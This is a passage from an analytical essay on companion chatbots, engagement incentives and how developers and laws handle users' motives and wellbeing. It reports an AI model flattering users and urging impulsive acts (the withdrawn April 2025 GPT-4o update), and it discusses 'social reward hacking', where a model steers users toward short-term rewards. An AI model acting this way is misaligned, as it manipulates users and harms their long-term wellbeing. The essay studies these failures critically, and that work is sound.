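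A stripped-down version shows the problem. Suppose that after each reply the man's impulsive side carries on with probability *p*, and otherwise his deliberate side ends the session because he has something better to do. The session then lasts 1/(1 − *p*) replies on average. If each reply is worth *v* to him and the same time spent elsewhere is worth *w*, his total gain is

(*v* − *w*) / (1 − *p*)

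which is negative, because *v* is less than *w*. If the company adds cliffhangers that raise *p* from 0.8 to 0.9, the average session grows from 5 replies to 10, and his loss doubles. The company could instead improve the replies until *v* exceeds *w*, in which case he would also stay longer but would gain from it. The usage data would rise in both cases. In the full model, people who foresee the loss may give up the platform altogether, so engagement can climb steadily until users suddenly quit.

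The model assumes the platform isn't greedy, so its result is awkward even for well-meaning companies. The result also supports asking people what they want, because their deliberate side is more likely to be in charge when they answer a question than during a late-night chatbot session.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat users' underlying values as fixed. Hannah Rose Kirk and her co-authors question this in *Why Human–AI Relationships Need Socioaffective Alignment* (2025). They argue that a user and an AI influence each other over time, so an AI may help create the preferences that developers want it to satisfy. It could then score well by using social cues to steer the user towards short-term rewards at the expense of long-term wellbeing, which they call social reward hacking. Socioaffective alignment means making a model behave well within this changing relationship.

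The essay describes conflicts within a person between wellbeing now and later, between guidance and autonomy, and between AI companionship and human bonds. It proposes judging models by whether they support basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others. A critic could object that this replaces one disputed measure of wellbeing with another. The needs can also conflict, as when a man freely chooses the ship's doctor over his friends, and the essay offers no formula for such cases. Its most useful advice to a developer is to study how a user's preferences change over months, which a transcript of one evening can't show.

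### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' feedback contributed to this behaviour. During training, the company scores a model's replies on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

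OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

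A user who gives a thumbs-up or ticks "entertainment" as their motive has supplied evidence, and the company is still responsible for how it uses that evidence. In its earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Like delayed ratings of Claude's advice, this should help when people come to regret what they were told, but not when they never recognise the harm.

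OpenAI also admitted that it had not focused primarily on people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that it had seen less of this a year earlier. So even a company with an enormous record of conversations can be slow to respond to how people use its product.

The episode only weakly supports overriding individual users. The testers whose doubts proved right were judging the model's general behaviour, and could do so without knowing whether any particular person was lonely. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user tests look good. A company can make a model less flattering for everyone without monitoring anyone's wellbeing, although some users will miss the flattery.

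### Four rules and three cases

A company can use at least four rules to decide what its chatbot should aim at. It can follow the user's stated motive, infer a motive from conversations, aim at measured wellbeing, or ask the user again after giving them information and time to reflect. The table applies each rule to three invented people.

The man with the ship's doctor says he comes for fun and has stopped seeing his friends. A woman whose illness keeps her at home says she comes for company, and the chatbot does make her life better. An accountant says he uses a chatbot for work, and he now asks it the questions he used to ask his colleagues.

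| Rule | Role-player | Housebound woman | Accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the stated motive | Continues the story | Keeps her company | Answers his questions |
| Infer the motive | May ask about his friends | Keeps her company, or treats her as a risk | Answers his questions |
| Aim at measured wellbeing | Encourages him to see people | Depends on the measure | Probably detects nothing |
| Ask again after reflection | Asks whether he is content with the change | Confirms that she is happy with it | Asks whom he would otherwise have consulted |

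It is hard to tell whether a role-player is speaking for himself or for his character. If a man playing a sailor in the middle of the Atlantic writes "I haven't seen a friend in weeks", he may be confessing his own loneliness or just staying in character. A model that broke off the story whenever a character was lonely would be a tiresome writing partner, but if it never did so, it might miss the man's only mention of the problem. A wellbeing questionnaire would probably detect his shrinking social life but not its cause. If he has withdrawn because he is depressed, losing the ship's doctor the chatbot plays could leave him with even less company.

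Asking him again works better because he can say which of the two it is. The model would need to step out of the story at a natural break, mention what it has noticed and ask whether he is happy with how things are going. If he replies that his friends were dull and the saga is the best thing he has ever written, the model should probably drop the subject unless he later gives it a reason to ask again. His answer is less useful if months of devotion from the chatbot have shaped it, or if he expects to lose the doctor by giving the wrong one.

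Following the housebound woman's stated motive gives the right result. A company that infers her motive would also identify it correctly, but if it treats companionship as a warning sign, it would interrupt someone it is helping. A company that goes by wellbeing has to choose between measuring her current wellbeing and measuring how it has changed. Her score may be low compared with other people's because she is ill and sees few people, even if it has risen since she began using the chatbot. A company that measures change would leave her alone until her illness got worse, and might then blame the chatbot.

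The chatbot can occasionally ask her again whether she has considered seeing more people without doing harm. Asking every week would be insulting, since she has considered it more than anyone. She should be able to turn the question off.

The accountant shows that a company can be right about a motive and still miss a harm. His stated motive is true, and his logs agree with it because they contain nothing except spreadsheets. Measuring his wellbeing is unlikely to help either. The break from AI reduced loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations on average. If a loneliness scale is as reliable as the six-item wellbeing measure on Character.AI, with an alpha of 0.88, the typical error in one person's change between two surveys is

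√2 × √(1 − 0.88) ≈ 0.49 standard deviations

so an effect of the average size would be lost in the error, even before his mood varied for other reasons.

A better question for him is "Who would you have asked about this before?" Answering takes a few seconds, and he may realise that he hasn't spoken to the woman across the desk since March. The model could also occasionally suggest asking a colleague when a colleague would know more, for example why a client's accounts have an odd gap. He and his colleagues may all prefer to work undisturbed, but the colleagues could also lose a chance to talk or to learn from his questions, and nobody has asked for their motives.

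Asking again therefore does the least damage across the three cases, but how well it works depends on the wording and timing of the question. A company could ask "Are you enjoying your time with your companion?" straight after an affectionate chat and present the answer as the user's considered view. A fairer version would ask at another time of day, describe the user's habit plainly and make it equally easy to continue, cut down or stop. In an emergency, such as suicidal intent, the model should respond to the danger without waiting to ask again, whatever motive the user gave.

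### What developers' documents require

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI announced the latest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explaining that models need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values behind the new version as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A new part describes how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. The model may therefore infer intent from these, within limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the instructions this way: the model should adjust to context without overgeneralising from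 it or overriding the details of a request.

The passages that Mowshowitz quotes come closest to the rule of asking again. In them, OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Its example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's decision.

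Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An angry email is a fairly easy case because the user will probably know by morning whether sending it was a mistake. The role-player may not find out for a year whether he made a mistake, and even then he won't know what his life would have been like otherwise.

The earlier, October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) deals with companionship more directly. Its instructions have different levels of authority. Context or a user's history can implicitly override the weakest ones, but no user can override those at the "root" level. A root-level section, "Respect real-world ties", bars the model from any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for relationships with people. Under this version, the man could get a saltier ship's doctor by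 asking for one, but he couldn't waive this protection by saying that he only comes for fun.

The examples in that section depend more on effects than on motives. When a user confesses romantic feelings, the model may answer that the feelings are fine as long as they don't harm the user's real relationships or make them withdraw from life. If a user is lonely one evening, the model can offer to talk, but it shouldn't say it wishes it could hold them. Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the same basic order of authority.

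In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" requires somebody at OpenAI to decide which hours are beneficial. But elsewhere in the post, the company says it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to follow according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, since that would make it a judge of morality on a very broad scale. It also acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent.

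OpenAI has added some measures that don't require the model to know a user's motive. When it introduced principles for users under 18 in December 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT shows break reminders during long sessions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company further clarified in August how models should relate to teenagers. The company has also made emotional reliance part of its standard safety testing for new models.

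Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more weight on what users would endorse on reflection. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is, someone we return to because they do us good, not out of compulsion. Reliance is acceptable under the constitution if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, a user who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about their having other support.

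This would suit the housebound woman, and it would let the accountant have his answers unless he had said he wanted to learn from his colleagues. It also requires Claude to predict what people would endorse, which is hard when Claude knows them only from their messages. The constitution balances this with respect for users' autonomy and warnings against paternalism. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A user may find a rule easier to check, but a model with good judgement might do better with the sailor who hasn't seen a friend in weeks.

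Character.AI's best-known safeguards depend on age and time. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for people under 18. It had already introduced a notice after an hour on the platform and reminders that the characters aren't real people. These safeguards are easy to apply because nobody has to interpret a conversation or guess at a motive. But an adult who has replaced his friends with a chatbot and talks to it for forty minutes at a time wouldn't see the one-hour notice.

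These documents describe intentions. Anthropic uses its constitution in training but warns that Claude may not always live up to it, and OpenAI says the Model Spec is partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 of the developers' own published statements about behaviour, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. It used the developers' own models as judges, so some of the gaps may come from inconsistent judging. The tested models are now old, but the approach would suit rules about reliance if the tests covered months of simulated conversation as well as single replies.

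### Companion-chatbot laws

The main American laws now in force define the products they cover by capability or design. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, defines companion chatbots by capability. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts, tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It requires a similar protocol and regular reminders that the companion isn't human.

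Both laws exempt some products based on their purpose, such as customer-service bots. California also exempts video game characters that can talk only about the game, as long as they can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit material. These exemptions don't depend on why a particular person opens the app. The man with the ship's doctor has the same protection in California whether he ticks "entertainment" or "companionship", and a company can't avoid its duties by showing that most of its users come for fun.
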